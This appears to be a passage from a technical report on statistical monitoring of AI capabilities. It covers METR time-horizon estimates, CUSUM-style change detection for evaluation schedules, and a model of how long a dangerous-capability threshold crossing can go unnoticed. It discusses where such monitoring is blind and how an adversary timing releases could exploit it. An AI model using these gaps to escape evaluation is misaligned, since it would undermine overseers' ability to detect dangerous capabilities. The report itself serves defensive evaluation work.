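Wide intervals make even large changes hard to establish. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially, although the newer model was obviously stronger. METR points out that the error in comparing two models is smaller than their separate intervals imply, because all models attempt largely the same tasks. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10%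 or 20% above the previous best.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The old suite had no task longer than 30 hours. With β = 1, a system with a 40-hour horizon would solve 30-hour tasks 57% of the time, so a further doubling would have been very hard to see on the old suite.

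### How far the estimates depend on the statistics

In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR fitted about a dozen kinds of curve to Claude Opus 4.6's results. Reasonable modelling choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, which suggests that the suite has too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model.

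The choice of tasks affects the estimated horizon more than the choice of curve does. When the analyst removed the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to about 7, while most models' horizons moved by 5 to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR regards the scores as genuine. Still, much of the apparent jump between the two models comes from a few tasks of one kind.

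Errors in the difficulty labels are another problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Experts estimated the length of 26 of the 31 tasks in the longest group. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, which would make the best models' measured horizons too long. The analyst added more noise to the labels, recorded how the horizons changed and projected the trend back to zero noise. This reduced the best models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%. Because the bias grows as a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks, it doesn't cancel out when comparing two models and can add to an apparent improvement.

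Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. They estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models and fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less extra capability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who raised an alarm at each doubling of the horizon would have done so too readily for models in that range.

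Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted unseen results better than the straight line did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree. They also found that their estimates of capability, C in the logistic model, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. The straight-line fit therefore seems to track capability well even where its conversion into minutes is wrong. An evaluator looking for changes could track C and skip the conversion. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours, and if the curve has another flat stretch there, modest progress would look dramatic when converted into minutes.

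Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlated only weakly with AI success on video-understanding tasks. Even within METR's suite, tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) allowed for this with an item response model. The success curve for a randomly drawn task is flatter than the curve for a task of typical difficulty. The choice of curve hardly matters near 50% success, but it changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report very different 80% horizons from the same results.

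Some analysts have also inferred from the curve that an agent's risk of failure declines as it gets further into a task, but Zhao proves that the curve can't support this conclusion. If the risk were the same in every minute of human work, the success rate would fall exponentially with task length, and the measured rates fall more slowly than that on long tasks. But the average curve would flatten in the same way if the risk per minute were constant within each task and higher in some tasks than in others, because the successes on long tasks would come mostly from the low-risk ones. For the slopes usually seen, a risk that rises during the task fits the curve equally well.

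Repeated runs of the same task help to separate these explanations because they show how much tasks of equal length differ. Zhao's estimates for the five best models in METR's older data are evidence against a constant or falling risk, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Settling the question would take experiments with longer and shorter versions of the same task. Without them, a horizon is weak evidence of how an agent would perform if one of its tasks became longer.

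### Does progress change the shape of the curve?

The logistic model with a common slope assumes that progress shifts the success curve along the difficulty scale without changing its shape. If hard tasks gained more than the model predicts, an evaluator relying on one number could miss progress where it matters most. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption, first on METR's data. It compared models released before September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, with models released afterwards. The table gives the yearly rise in success rate in percentage points. Its last column comes from a Rasch model in which only capability rises.

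| Human time | Before | After | After, as predicted by the Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

The fastest gains moved from short tasks to long ones. The Rasch model reproduces most of this shift from a steady rise in capability, so most of it isn't evidence of a new kind of progress. AI models already passed nearly all of the shortest tasks and had begun to pass longer ones, so further gains showed up mainly on the longer tasks. Only the longest tasks improved clearly faster than predicted. METR's data can't show whether better models or better scaffolds caused that extra improvement, because newer models nearly always ran with newer scaffolds.

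Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competitive programming problems that models answer without a scaffold. They estimated the capability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone, then checked whether the newer models did better on the hard problems than these estimates predicted. The newer models did better by about 0.40 in log odds, enough to raise the success rate on hard problems from 18% to 25%. This figure assumes that hard problems have the same slope as the others, meaning that the log odds of success rise equally fast with capability. The difference would vanish if the slope for hard problems were about a fifth steeper, but the data suggest it is shallower.

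The 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.60 when Meng and colleagues allow for the choice of models. It includes zero when they allow for the choice of developers, of which there are only eleven. Leaving out OpenAI's models cuts the uncorrected estimate from 0.45 to 0.15. The result is some evidence for a change of shape, but it covers only competitive programming.

Hard problems make up a third of LiveCodeBench, so a rise from 18% to 25% on them adds little more than two percentage points to the overall score. To detect that rise four times out of five, an evaluator who knew the old rate exactly would need about 200 hard problems, scored separately from the rest.

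## How should a fixed budget be spread over the year, and when should an alarm be raised?

With about 100 tasks a year, an evaluator who judges each round by itself detects the rise from 30% to 45% soonest by testing twice a year on 50 tasks each time, with a mean delay of 4.5 months. Monthly rounds of 8 tasks take about 11 months, but only about 5 if the evaluator keeps a running total of the evidence. These figures assume roughly one false alarm every six years and an independent chance of detecting the change in each round.

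### The mean and the tail of the delay

Suppose rounds come every Δ months, the change is equally likely to happen at any moment between two rounds, and each later round detects it with probability p, whatever the earlier rounds found. The wait for the first round after the change averages Δ/2. Let N be the average number of rounds up to and including the one that raises the alarm. The evaluator always needs one round and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. On average, then, 1/p − 1 rounds miss the change, and each miss costs Δ months:

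mean delay = Δ/2 + Δ(1/p − 1) = Δ(1/p − 1/2).

The chance of a long delay follows from the same assumptions. Take a delay of more than k whole intervals plus a fraction x of another. The first k rounds after the change must all miss it, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The round after those falls within the time limit only if the initial wait was shorter than xΔ, which has probability x, and it then succeeds with probability p. So

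P(delay > (k + x)Δ) = (1 − p)ᵏ(1 − px).

With quarterly rounds of 25 tasks, p is about 46%, and the chance that the delay exceeds seven and a half months (k = 2, x = 0.5) is about 23%.

### Four ways to spend 100 tasks

The table applies both formulas to the running example. As before, the evaluator knows the old success rate, draws fresh tasks for each round and runs each task once. Each bar keeps false alarms between 0.14 and 0.18 a year.

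| Schedule | Alarm at | False alarms a year | Detection probability | Mean delay (months) | Part due to misses | Delay over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 8 tasks | 6 or more | 0.14 | 9% | 10.8 | 10.3 | 33% |
| Quarterly, 25 tasks | 12 or more | 0.18 | 46% | 5.1 | 3.6 | 9% |
| Half-yearly, 50 tasks | 20 or more | 0.17 | 80% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4% |
| Yearly, 100 tasks | 35 or more | 0.16 | 98% | 6.2 | 0.2 | 2% |

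An intermediate interval is best because splitting a fixed budget into more rounds shortens the wait for the next round but makes each round more likely to miss the change. A yearly round almost never misses, so nearly all of the delay is the six-month average wait. Two rounds a year halve that wait and lower the detection probability only from 98% to 80%. Going from quarterly to monthly rounds cuts the interval to a third but also cuts the detection probability to a fifth, so the extra misses add more delay than the shorter wait saves.

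The best interval also depends on the size of the change. If the success rate jumps to 60% and the alarm thresholds stay the same, quarterly rounds are fastest, detecting the change after 1.8 months on average, compared with 2.7 for monthly rounds and 3.0 for half-yearly rounds. If the rate rises only to 37.5%, yearly rounds are fastest, taking about 10 months, compared with about 12 for half-yearly rounds and 27 for monthly rounds. An evaluator therefore has to decide on the smallest change worth detecting before choosing a schedule.

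Comparing schedules at different false alarm rates can reverse their ranking. If every round is allowed a false alarm probability of about 5%, however often the rounds come, monthly testing appears best. A monthly bar of 5 out of 8 gives 5.8% per round and cuts the mean delay to 3.3 months. But twelve such rounds produce 0.70 false alarms a year (one every 17 months), four times as many as the quarterly schedule in the table. Quarterly rounds with a bar of 10 produce a similar number, 0.76 a year, and have a mean delay of only 2.5 months, so much of the apparent advantage of frequent testing came from the looser alarm rule.

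An evaluator can also set the acceptable delay first. Most of the statistical literature fixes the frequency of false alarms and then minimises the delay, but *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) fixes the required delay and then minimises false alarms. This suits a developer whose safety buffer covers a certain number of months. For example, if the mean delay with half-yearly rounds has to be under four months, the bar must come down from 20 to 19 out of 50. This brings the mean delay to 3.9 months but raises false alarms from 0.17 to 0.28 a year.

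### Adding up evidence across rounds

The rules so far use only the latest round's score. Scores of 5 out of 8 in two consecutive months raise no alarm, although together they are fairly unusual for a system with a 30% success rate. Walter Shewhart's control charts, the oldest method in factory quality control, have the same weakness. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that ignoring past measurements can delay detection unacceptably when the change is small.

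Page's remedy, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM, keeps a running total. For the rise from 30% to 45% it works like this:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each success, add ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.405. After each failure, add ln(0.55/0.70) = −0.241. Each number is the logarithm of how much more likely that result is under the new rate than under the old one.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
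4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

While the success rate is still 30%, the total falls by 0.047 per task on average, so it keeps returning to zero. Once the rate is 45%, the total rises by 0.050 per task on average. A system may spend years at the old rate, and without the third step the total would sink far below zero in that time and have to climb all the way back before an alarm was possible.

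The evaluator can update the total once per round instead of after every task. *A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* (2000) covers both versions. With 8 tasks per round, the scores in step 2 add up to 0.647 × (number of successes − 2.98), so the evaluator can add the number of successes each month and subtract 3. Suppose the rounds after a change give 4, 3, 5, 2 and 5 successes. The total is then 1, 1, 3, 2 and 4. With the alarm set at 4, it is raised in the fifth round, although none of the five rounds reached the 6 successes that the memoryless rule required.

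Here are the results for three of the schedules, from exact calculations that average over the date of the change and over where the total happened to stand at that moment:

| Schedule | Subtract each round | Alarm at a total of | False alarms a year | Mean delay (months) | Mean delay without a total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 8 tasks | 3 | 4 | 0.18 | 5.1 | 10.8 |
| Quarterly, 25 tasks | 9 | 4 | 0.13 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
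| Half-yearly, 50 tasks | 18 | 2 | 0.18 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Adding up results across rounds halves the detection delay for monthly rounds but slightly increases false alarms. For quarterly rounds, it leaves the delay unchanged and cuts false alarms by about a quarter. It does almost nothing for half-yearly rounds, because a single round already catches the change four times out of five. Accumulation mainly helps evaluators who test often on few tasks, and it makes the choice of interval much less important.

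### How long the total takes to climb

For rules of this kind, statisticians measure false alarms by the *average run length*, the mean number of observations until an alarm when nothing has changed. In the running example, an average run length of 500 tasks means one false alarm every five years.

Measuring the delay is harder, because it depends on when the change comes and on the results before it. A rule could detect changes in the first month quickly and later ones slowly, and no rule is best for every date. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) defines the worst case as the average delay under the least favourable date and the least favourable earlier results. The best rule is the one that makes this delay as short as possible for a given average run length. For CUSUM, the worst case occurs when the total is exactly zero as the change arrives. Lorden showed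 that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal.

Lorden's criterion may look too pessimistic, and Moshe Pollak proposed a milder one that still assumes the worst date for the change but averages over the results before it. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain the difference by imagining an adversary who picks the date. Under Lorden's criterion the adversary can see the results so far, while under Pollak's the adversary knows only how the rule performs. A developer who could see the evaluator's running total and time a new model accordingly would be an adversary of Lorden's kind. The choice of criterion doesn't matter for CUSUM, because both give the same delay.

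Evaluators who expect no adversary and can state in advance how likely the change is in each period can minimise the average delay with a rule by Albert Shiryaev. If they can't state this, they can use the related Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which needs no such forecast. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), the Shiryaev–Roberts rule has a shorter average delay than CUSUM when the change comes long after monitoring began, but CUSUM does better in Lorden's worst case.

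The length of the delay depends on how much each task reveals. Let p₀ be the old success rate and p₁ the new one. The average gain of the total per task after the change is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in *nats*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. For the rise from 30% to 45%, D is 0.0498 nats. For a rise half as large, it is 0.0128, about a quarter as much. On tasks that the system already solves 95% of the time, the same improvement in capability that produced the rise from 30% to 45% gives a D of only 0.0068 nats.

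Before a change, the total has to climb against its downward drift to cause a false alarm, and the chance that it gets as high as h before falling back to zero shrinks roughly in proportion to e⁻ʰ. To make false alarms ten times rarer, the evaluator therefore raises the threshold by about ln 10, or 2.3. After a change, the total climbs by D per task, so the higher threshold costs about 2.3/D more tasks. This is why the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. For very long run lengths γ, Veeravalli and Banerjee give the delay as approximately

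ln γ / D.

With γ = 500, the formula gives 125 tasks, which is far too many. It leaves out terms that become negligible only when false alarms are extremely rare. In simulations of Shiryaev's rule, even a more refined formula overstated the delay by half (10.3 observations instead of 6.9) when the false alarm probability was 12%. When that probability was about one in 180,000, the error fell to 9%. AI evaluators run few tasks a year and have one false alarm every few years, so they are closer to the 12% case.

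A standard approximation that keeps the missing terms is

tasks between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0472,

tasks from the change to the alarm ≈ (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / 0.0498.

The 0.0472 in the first line is the average loss per task before the change. Setting that line to 500 gives h = 3.33, and the second line then gives about 47 tasks. The approximation assumes the total stops exactly at the threshold, but the total actually jumps a little past it, so an evaluator should set the final threshold by exact calculation or simulation. The approximation is still accurate enough for planning. Forty-seven tasks are just under six monthly rounds of 8, and the exact calculation for the monthly rule, starting from a total of zero, gives 6.1 rounds.

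The simple choice h = ln 500 = 6.2 guarantees an average run length of at least 500 tasks. But by the approximation, the actual run length is over 10,000 tasks, or a century of testing at this budget, and the detection delay is about 105 tasks. By the same formulas, an evaluator who wanted false alarms to be ten times rarer, at one per 5,000 tasks, would wait about 90 tasks to detect a change instead of 47.

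The detection delay in months is the number of tasks needed multiplied by the months between tasks. *Stochastic Surveillance Strategies for Spatial Quickest Detection* (2012) does this conversion for a system that watches several regions at once, with a separate CUSUM for each. Evaluators who track several capabilities face a similar problem. If the year's 100 tasks have to cover four kinds of danger, with one running total for each and 0.2 false alarms a year among them, each total gets 25 tasks a year. Each may then raise one false alarm in 20 years, which is again one per 500 tasks. Detecting the rise still takes about 47 tasks, but these now take almost two years.

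### Single tasks, batches and follow-up rounds

An evaluator who accumulates results could run one task every few days instead of waiting for a round, and factory statisticians tend to recommend this approach. In *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources*, Reynolds and Stoumbos (2004) held the number of measurements per unit of time fixed and found that single measurements combined with CUSUM or a similar rule worked best. Only charts that ignore earlier results did better with groups. For pass-or-fail results, an earlier paper by Reynolds and Stoumbos found that a CUSUM updated after each item detected changes substantially faster than judging groups separately, and also faster than a CUSUM over groups. *Sample size and the Binomial CUSUM Control Chart* (2001) adds that the advantage is greatest for large changes and for rules that allow frequent false alarms.

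The results for pass-or-fail items come from production lines where inspectors check every item. On a production line, a group takes time to fill and may mix items from before and after the change. An AI evaluator can save up tasks and run all 50 on one day, so every task in the first round after a change tests the changed system. With half-yearly rounds, the evaluator has 50 such results three months after the change on average, whereas collecting 50 takes six months if single tasks are spread evenly over the year. In the running example, with both methods starting from zero, the single-task CUSUM takes 47 tasks, or 5.6 months, to detect the change, and the half-yearly total takes 4.4 months.

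But this advantage exists because rounds of 50 tasks happen to suit a rise to 45%. After a jump to 60%, the single-task CUSUM needs only about 20 tasks, or 2.4 months, while half-yearly rounds take at least three months on average. Reynolds and Stoumbos considered several kinds of change, including brief ones and slow drifts, which is probably part of why single measurements did best in their comparison. Small, frequent rounds with a running total are a reasonable choice for an evaluator who doesn't know how large the change will be.

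Using the results to choose when to test again makes better use of the budget. In *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals*, Reynolds, Amin and colleagues (1988) proposed taking the next sample sooner after a suspicious result than after an ordinary one. *Variable sampling in multiparameter Shewhart charts* reports that such schedules are substantially more efficient than fixed ones.

In the running example, suppose the evaluator tests the system on 20 tasks a quarter. If it solves 9 or more, the evaluator immediately runs 40 fresh tasks and raises an alarm if the system solves at least 14 of them. While nothing has changed, a follow-up happens about once every two years, so the plan uses an average of 98 tasks a year. It produces 0.13 false alarms a year, and its mean delay is 4.0 months, shorter than that of any fixed schedule in the tables. The evaluator needs to keep 40 spare tasks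 ready and have enough staff to run them at short notice.

### When the success rates are uncertain

The calculations above assume that the evaluator knows both the old rate and the new one. A wrong guess about the new rate has little effect on detection time here. If the rate rises only to 37.5%, a CUSUM designed for a rise to 45% needs roughly 110 tasks to detect the change, compared with 105 for one designed for 37.5%.

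Mistakes about the old rate are more serious. If the system's true rate was already 35%, the same CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 170 tasks instead of every 500. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) deals with this by designing the rule for the least favourable case within a stated range, and shows that the extra delay stays within a known factor when false alarms are rare. If the old rate could be anything up to 35% and the evaluator wants to catch a rise to 45% or more, the least favourable case is a rise from 35% to 45%. Designing for that case keeps false alarms at least 500 tasks apart on average, but allowing for five points of uncertainty about the old rate lengthens the delay from 47 tasks to about 80, or by about four months.

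Another approach estimates the new rate from the data by trying every plausible start date and new rate and keeping the combination that fits best. Lorden showed that this works as well as knowing the new rate, once false alarms are rare enough. The method has to store all past results, which is a burden with a fast sensor but hardly matters with 100 evaluation results a year. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the robust rule sometimes does significantly better than this method when false alarms are moderately frequent.

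### When rounds miss together

The formula for the mean delay depends heavily on the assumption that rounds are independent. But a suite may miss the same change in every round, because all its tasks are too easy or too hard, or because the system improved at something the suite doesn't include. Without its few machine-learning research tasks, for example, METR's suite would have missed much of Claude Opus 4.6's gain in every round. A running total doesn't help in this situation, because the scores look the same as before the change.

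Let b be the probability that the suite is blind to the change. The chance of a long delay becomes

b + (1 − b)(1 − p)ᵏ(1 − px),

which never falls below b, however long the evaluator keeps testing. With b = 10% and quarterly rounds, the chance that the delay exceeds one year doubles from 9% to 18%. For two years, it rises from under 1% to 11%. The mean delay is no longer finite, so it can only describe the changes that the suite is able to detect.

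The mean delay is also longer when the suite detects some kinds of change poorly. Suppose half of all changes strongly affect the kinds of task in the suite, and each quarterly round detects them with probability 80%. The other half affect those tasks weakly, and each round detects them with probability 12%. The average detection probability is 46%, the same as before. But a miss is now evidence that the change is of the weaker kind, so the chance that the next round detects it drops to about 25%. The mean delay rises from about 5 months to 13. Averaging the detection probabilities before applying the formula always gives too short a delay, because the rarely detected changes add more to the mean than the easily detected ones subtract.

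Reusing tasks has a similar effect. If the evaluator runs the same 25 tasks every quarter and keeps the bar at 12, a selection that happens to be unusually hard will still be hard in the next round. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between repeated runs on programming problems. At that correlation, a round that follows a miss catches the change only about 22% of the time. At the 0.48 from ClawsBench, it does so about 31% of the time. False alarms cluster too, because scores on an easy selection can exceed the bar round after round. Comparing each task with its own earlier results removes much of this problem, but it still misses changes that the tasks can't detect.

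Evaluators can test the independence assumption before relying on it. They can take two systems known to differ, run several rounds on each, and check whether the rounds that miss the difference are scattered or always involve the same suite or the same kind of improvement. They need several pairs that differ in various ways, because a suite may be sensitive to one improvement and miss the next.

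Using more than one suite also helps. Suppose the evaluator alternates between two suites, each with an independent 10% chance of being unable to detect a given change. The chance that a change goes unnoticed for more than two years falls from 11% to about 3%, with no extra runs. The gain is smaller if the same people wrote both suites and left out the same things.

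## How long can the crossing of a danger threshold go unnoticed?

A system can stay above a danger threshold indefinitely without anyone noticing if the evaluator has few tests for the levels beyond it. In the model of Bova, Di Stefano and Han, an evaluator with few but evenly spread tests misses about 8% of crossings, and 41% if its tests nearly run out one level above the threshold. The model describes a system that improves steadily past a fixed level, whereas the system in the running example jumps suddenly.

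### How the model works

Bova and colleagues place all dangerous capabilities, and the tests for them, on one scale of severity, which runs from 0 to 10 in their illustrations. The system has a true level, Y, and fails every test above it. Tests at or below Y may detect the danger or miss it, and a function r(y), the *test sensitivity*, gives the rate of detection at each level. If r is 0.5, for example, the tests that cover a tenth of a level have about a 5% chance of detecting a danger there.

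The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects a danger. Bova and colleagues chose the highest because evaluators mainly want to spot dangerous capabilities as early as possible. This estimate is a lower bound on the true level. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can't establish an upper bound, since further training or better tools might let the system pass tests it has failed.

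Let F(y) be the probability that the estimate is no higher than y, and f(y) its density. The formula for F takes three steps.

1. For the estimate to be y, the tests at y must detect a danger and no test above y may do so. Hence f(y) = r(y) · F(y).
2. The density f is the rate of change of F, so r(y) = f(y)/F(y) is the rate of change of ln F(y).
3. No test detects anything above the true level, so F(Y) = 1 and ln F(Y) = 0. Adding up the changes in ln F between ŷ and Y gives

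F(ŷ) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from ŷ to Y.

Dividing the scale into thin slices makes the formula easier to understand. With r = 0.5, each slice a tenth of a level wide has a 95% chance of detecting nothing, so the chance that ten slices all detect nothing is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. As the slices get thinner, the chance of detecting nothing across the whole level approaches e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%. Both this calculation and the paper's proof assume that the slices are independent, meaning that failing the more severe tests doesn't change the chance of passing the next one down.

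Statisticians call r the *reversed hazard rate*, which *Some More Properties of the Unit-Gompertz Distribution* (2020) defines as the same ratio, f/F. An ordinary hazard rate is the failure rate among machines that have survived so far. The reversed rate works down from the top of the scale and gives the rate of detection at a level, given that nothing more severe has been detected. *Continuously updated estimation of conditional hazard functions* (2025) contains the same exponential formula for data in which researchers know only an upper limit for some durations.

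### Bias, missed crossings and delay

R(a, b) is the total sensitivity between levels a and b, the integral of r from a to b. T is the danger threshold, and M is the top of the scale.

The **bias** is the average estimate minus the true level. Since the estimate can't fall below zero, its average is Y minus the integral of F from 0 to Y, and so

bias = −∫ F(y) dy, from 0 to Y.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the bias is −(1 − e^(−kY))/k, which quickly approaches −1/k as Y grows. The bias is negative under Bova and colleagues' definition, although they describe it as positive. Its size is the average amount by which the estimate falls short.

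The **chance of having detected the crossing** by the time the system reaches level Y is

1 − exp(−R(T, Y)).

The **chance of missing it altogether**, which is the undetected share in this model, is

C = exp(−R(T, M)).

These two formulas include only tests above the threshold. Tests below it help the evaluator follow the system's progress towards the threshold but can't show that the system has crossed it.

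The **expected delay** needs an assumption about speed, and Bova and colleagues let the danger rise by one level per time step. The crossing is then still undetected s steps later with probability exp(−R(T, T + s)). Averaging over the detected crossings alone gives

expected delay = ( ∫ exp(−R(T, T + s)) ds − (M − T) · C ) / (1 − C),

with the integral running from 0 to M − T. The integral counts every undetected crossing as a delay of M − T steps, and the subtraction takes those out again. For a constant sensitivity k, the formula reduces to

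1/k − (M − T) · C / (1 − C).

### The published scenarios

Bova and colleagues compare two evaluators, one four times as sensitive as the other, with the threshold at level 5. They report expected delays of 0.5 and 1.5 steps. Sensitivities (k) of 2 and 0.5 per level reproduce these figures. For example, when k = 0.5, C is e⁻²·⁵, or 8.2%, and the expected delay is 2 − 5 × 0.082/0.918 = 1.55 steps. The table uses the same two sensitivities for the other scenarios.

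| Scenario | Missed, rate 2 | Expected delay, rate 2 | Missed, rate 0.5 | Expected delay, rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant sensitivity | under 0.01% | 0.50 | 8% | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 0.47 | 41% | 1.27 |
| Reversed: 0.1 up to level 6, full rate above | 0.03% | 1.40 | 12% | 2.17 |
| No tests between levels 4 and 7 | 0.2% | 2.49 | 22% | 3.14 |
| Sensitivity falls above level 6, threshold at 8 | 82% | 0.97 | 82% | 0.97 |

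The rates are inferred from the reported results, and one result fits less well. Bova and colleagues say that reversing the sensitivities adds about one step to the delay, but with these rates it adds 0.9 steps for the stronger evaluator and 0.6 for the weaker one. The rates are worth checking against the plots in the paper before reuse.

When sensitivity is constant, even the weaker evaluator does well, which Bova and colleagues attribute to consistent testing. It has another 39% chance of noticing at each further level of danger, and there are five levels above the threshold.

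**Sensitivity falls above level 6** when evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests. They then have one well-covered level in which to catch the crossing and four that they hardly test. The weaker evaluator's expected delay falls only because it excludes missed crossings. As the system's true level rises from 6 to 10, the average shortfall in the stronger evaluator's estimate grows from 0.5 to 3.6 levels.

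With reversed sensitivities, the evaluator concentrates on severe dangers and neglects the rest. The evaluator has only about a 10% chance of catching the system between levels 5 and 6, so most crossings stay hidden for at least one step. There is also almost no warning beforehand, because the average estimate is about 1 when the true level is 5.

The stronger evaluator's average estimate then jumps from 1.5 to 6.0 as the system moves from level 6 to level 7, although the true danger has risen by only one level. Someone looking only at the estimates would see a sharp acceleration. Bova and colleagues discuss a similar situation, in which new tests suddenly show faster growth. They point out that the danger may have started to rise faster or the old tests may have underestimated it, and they recommend extensive follow-up testing because new information is so valuable at that point.

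If a gap in the evaluator's tests covers the levels just above the threshold, the chance of detection stays at zero until the system reaches the next group of tests. Bova and colleagues give no figures for this case, and the gap limits of 4 and 7 in the table are only an example. In that example, the gap extends two levels past the threshold and adds about two steps to the stronger evaluator's delay.

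Bova and colleagues also test a higher threshold, past the point where the evaluators' sensitivity drops. They report a miss probability above 80% and a conditional delay of around one step, which matches a threshold at level 8. Both evaluators have a sensitivity of 0.1 from that level on, so they do equally badly. The delay is short because any detection has to happen within the two steps before the system reaches level 10, the end of the scale. If the scale went on forever at the same sensitivity, the mean delay would be ten steps. Lowering the threshold to level 3 would cut the weaker evaluator's missed crossings from 41% to 15%.

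### Dividing effort between the frontier and the threshold

Suppose an evaluator is limited to a total sensitivity of 5 above the threshold. Spreading it evenly over levels 5 to 10 gives an expected delay of 0.97 steps, while concentrating it in the first level above the threshold gives 0.19 steps. The evaluator misses 0.7% of crossings either way. An evaluator who cared only about detecting this crossing should therefore put every test just above the threshold.

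Bova and colleagues advise against testing only at the danger threshold. An evaluator who does so can't see capability rising toward the threshold, and may take the lack of evidence as a reason to cut funding for tests or to let development speed up. The threshold could also be set too high, so that harm occurs before any test can detect the danger. They add that a combination of capabilities may be more dangerous than any of them alone, and that governments need time to prepare research and policy for when the threshold is crossed.

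Testing only near the current estimate is no better. An evaluator with an accurate forecast of the next system's danger level should test only at and just below that level. But forecasts are based on past estimates, which tend to be too low, so the new tests are too easy and the next estimate is also too low. These errors accumulate, and an evaluator who relies on the past trend will be late to notice when danger starts to rise faster.

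They therefore advise dividing each period's budget between tests near the estimated frontier and tests of more severe dangers. The near tests track progress, and the severe ones limit how late a crossing can be noticed. They don't derive a best ratio, which in this model would depend on how far away the threshold is and how uncertain the evaluator is about the speed of progress.

An evaluator who starts building tests late also has less time to reach the same sensitivity and knows less about what to target. Bova and colleagues expect competition between developers to make this worse. In their simulation of a competitive market, generous early funding pays for tests that stay ahead of the systems for a while, and the bias shrinks. Meanwhile, investment falls, the systems become too capable for the early tests, and a large bias appears just past the threshold. Policymakers may be especially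 poorly prepared for this because the estimates had been good until then.

### Does danger lie on one scale?

Bova and colleagues justify the single scale by noting that evaluators and safety researchers expect more severe capabilities to be harder for AI systems to achieve. They treat any overlap between tests as a composite test with its own level.

General benchmarks give this some support. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), one weighted combination of benchmark scores accounts for 79.4% of the variance between models, and a comparison with random data finds no second factor. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also finds one large component. A second, borderline component sets apart models that are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models. Benchmarks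 agree partly because newer and larger models tend to do better at everything, so the correlations depend on which models are included, as Epoch AI warns.

These tests measure general skill, so a strong common factor in them doesn't show that dangerous capabilities arrive in order of severity. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the milder capabilities evaluators watch for as warning signs could appear at the same time as the dangerous ones, for instance if a single advance produced both. The evaluator would then get no warning, but in the model the share missed stays the same, since it depends only on the tests above the threshold.

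A single scale describes a model's behaviour less well than its skill. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, several of which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. One factor explains 47% of the variance and fits poorly, while three factors explain 77%. A danger score that included a system's willingness to cause harm would probably need more than one dimension.

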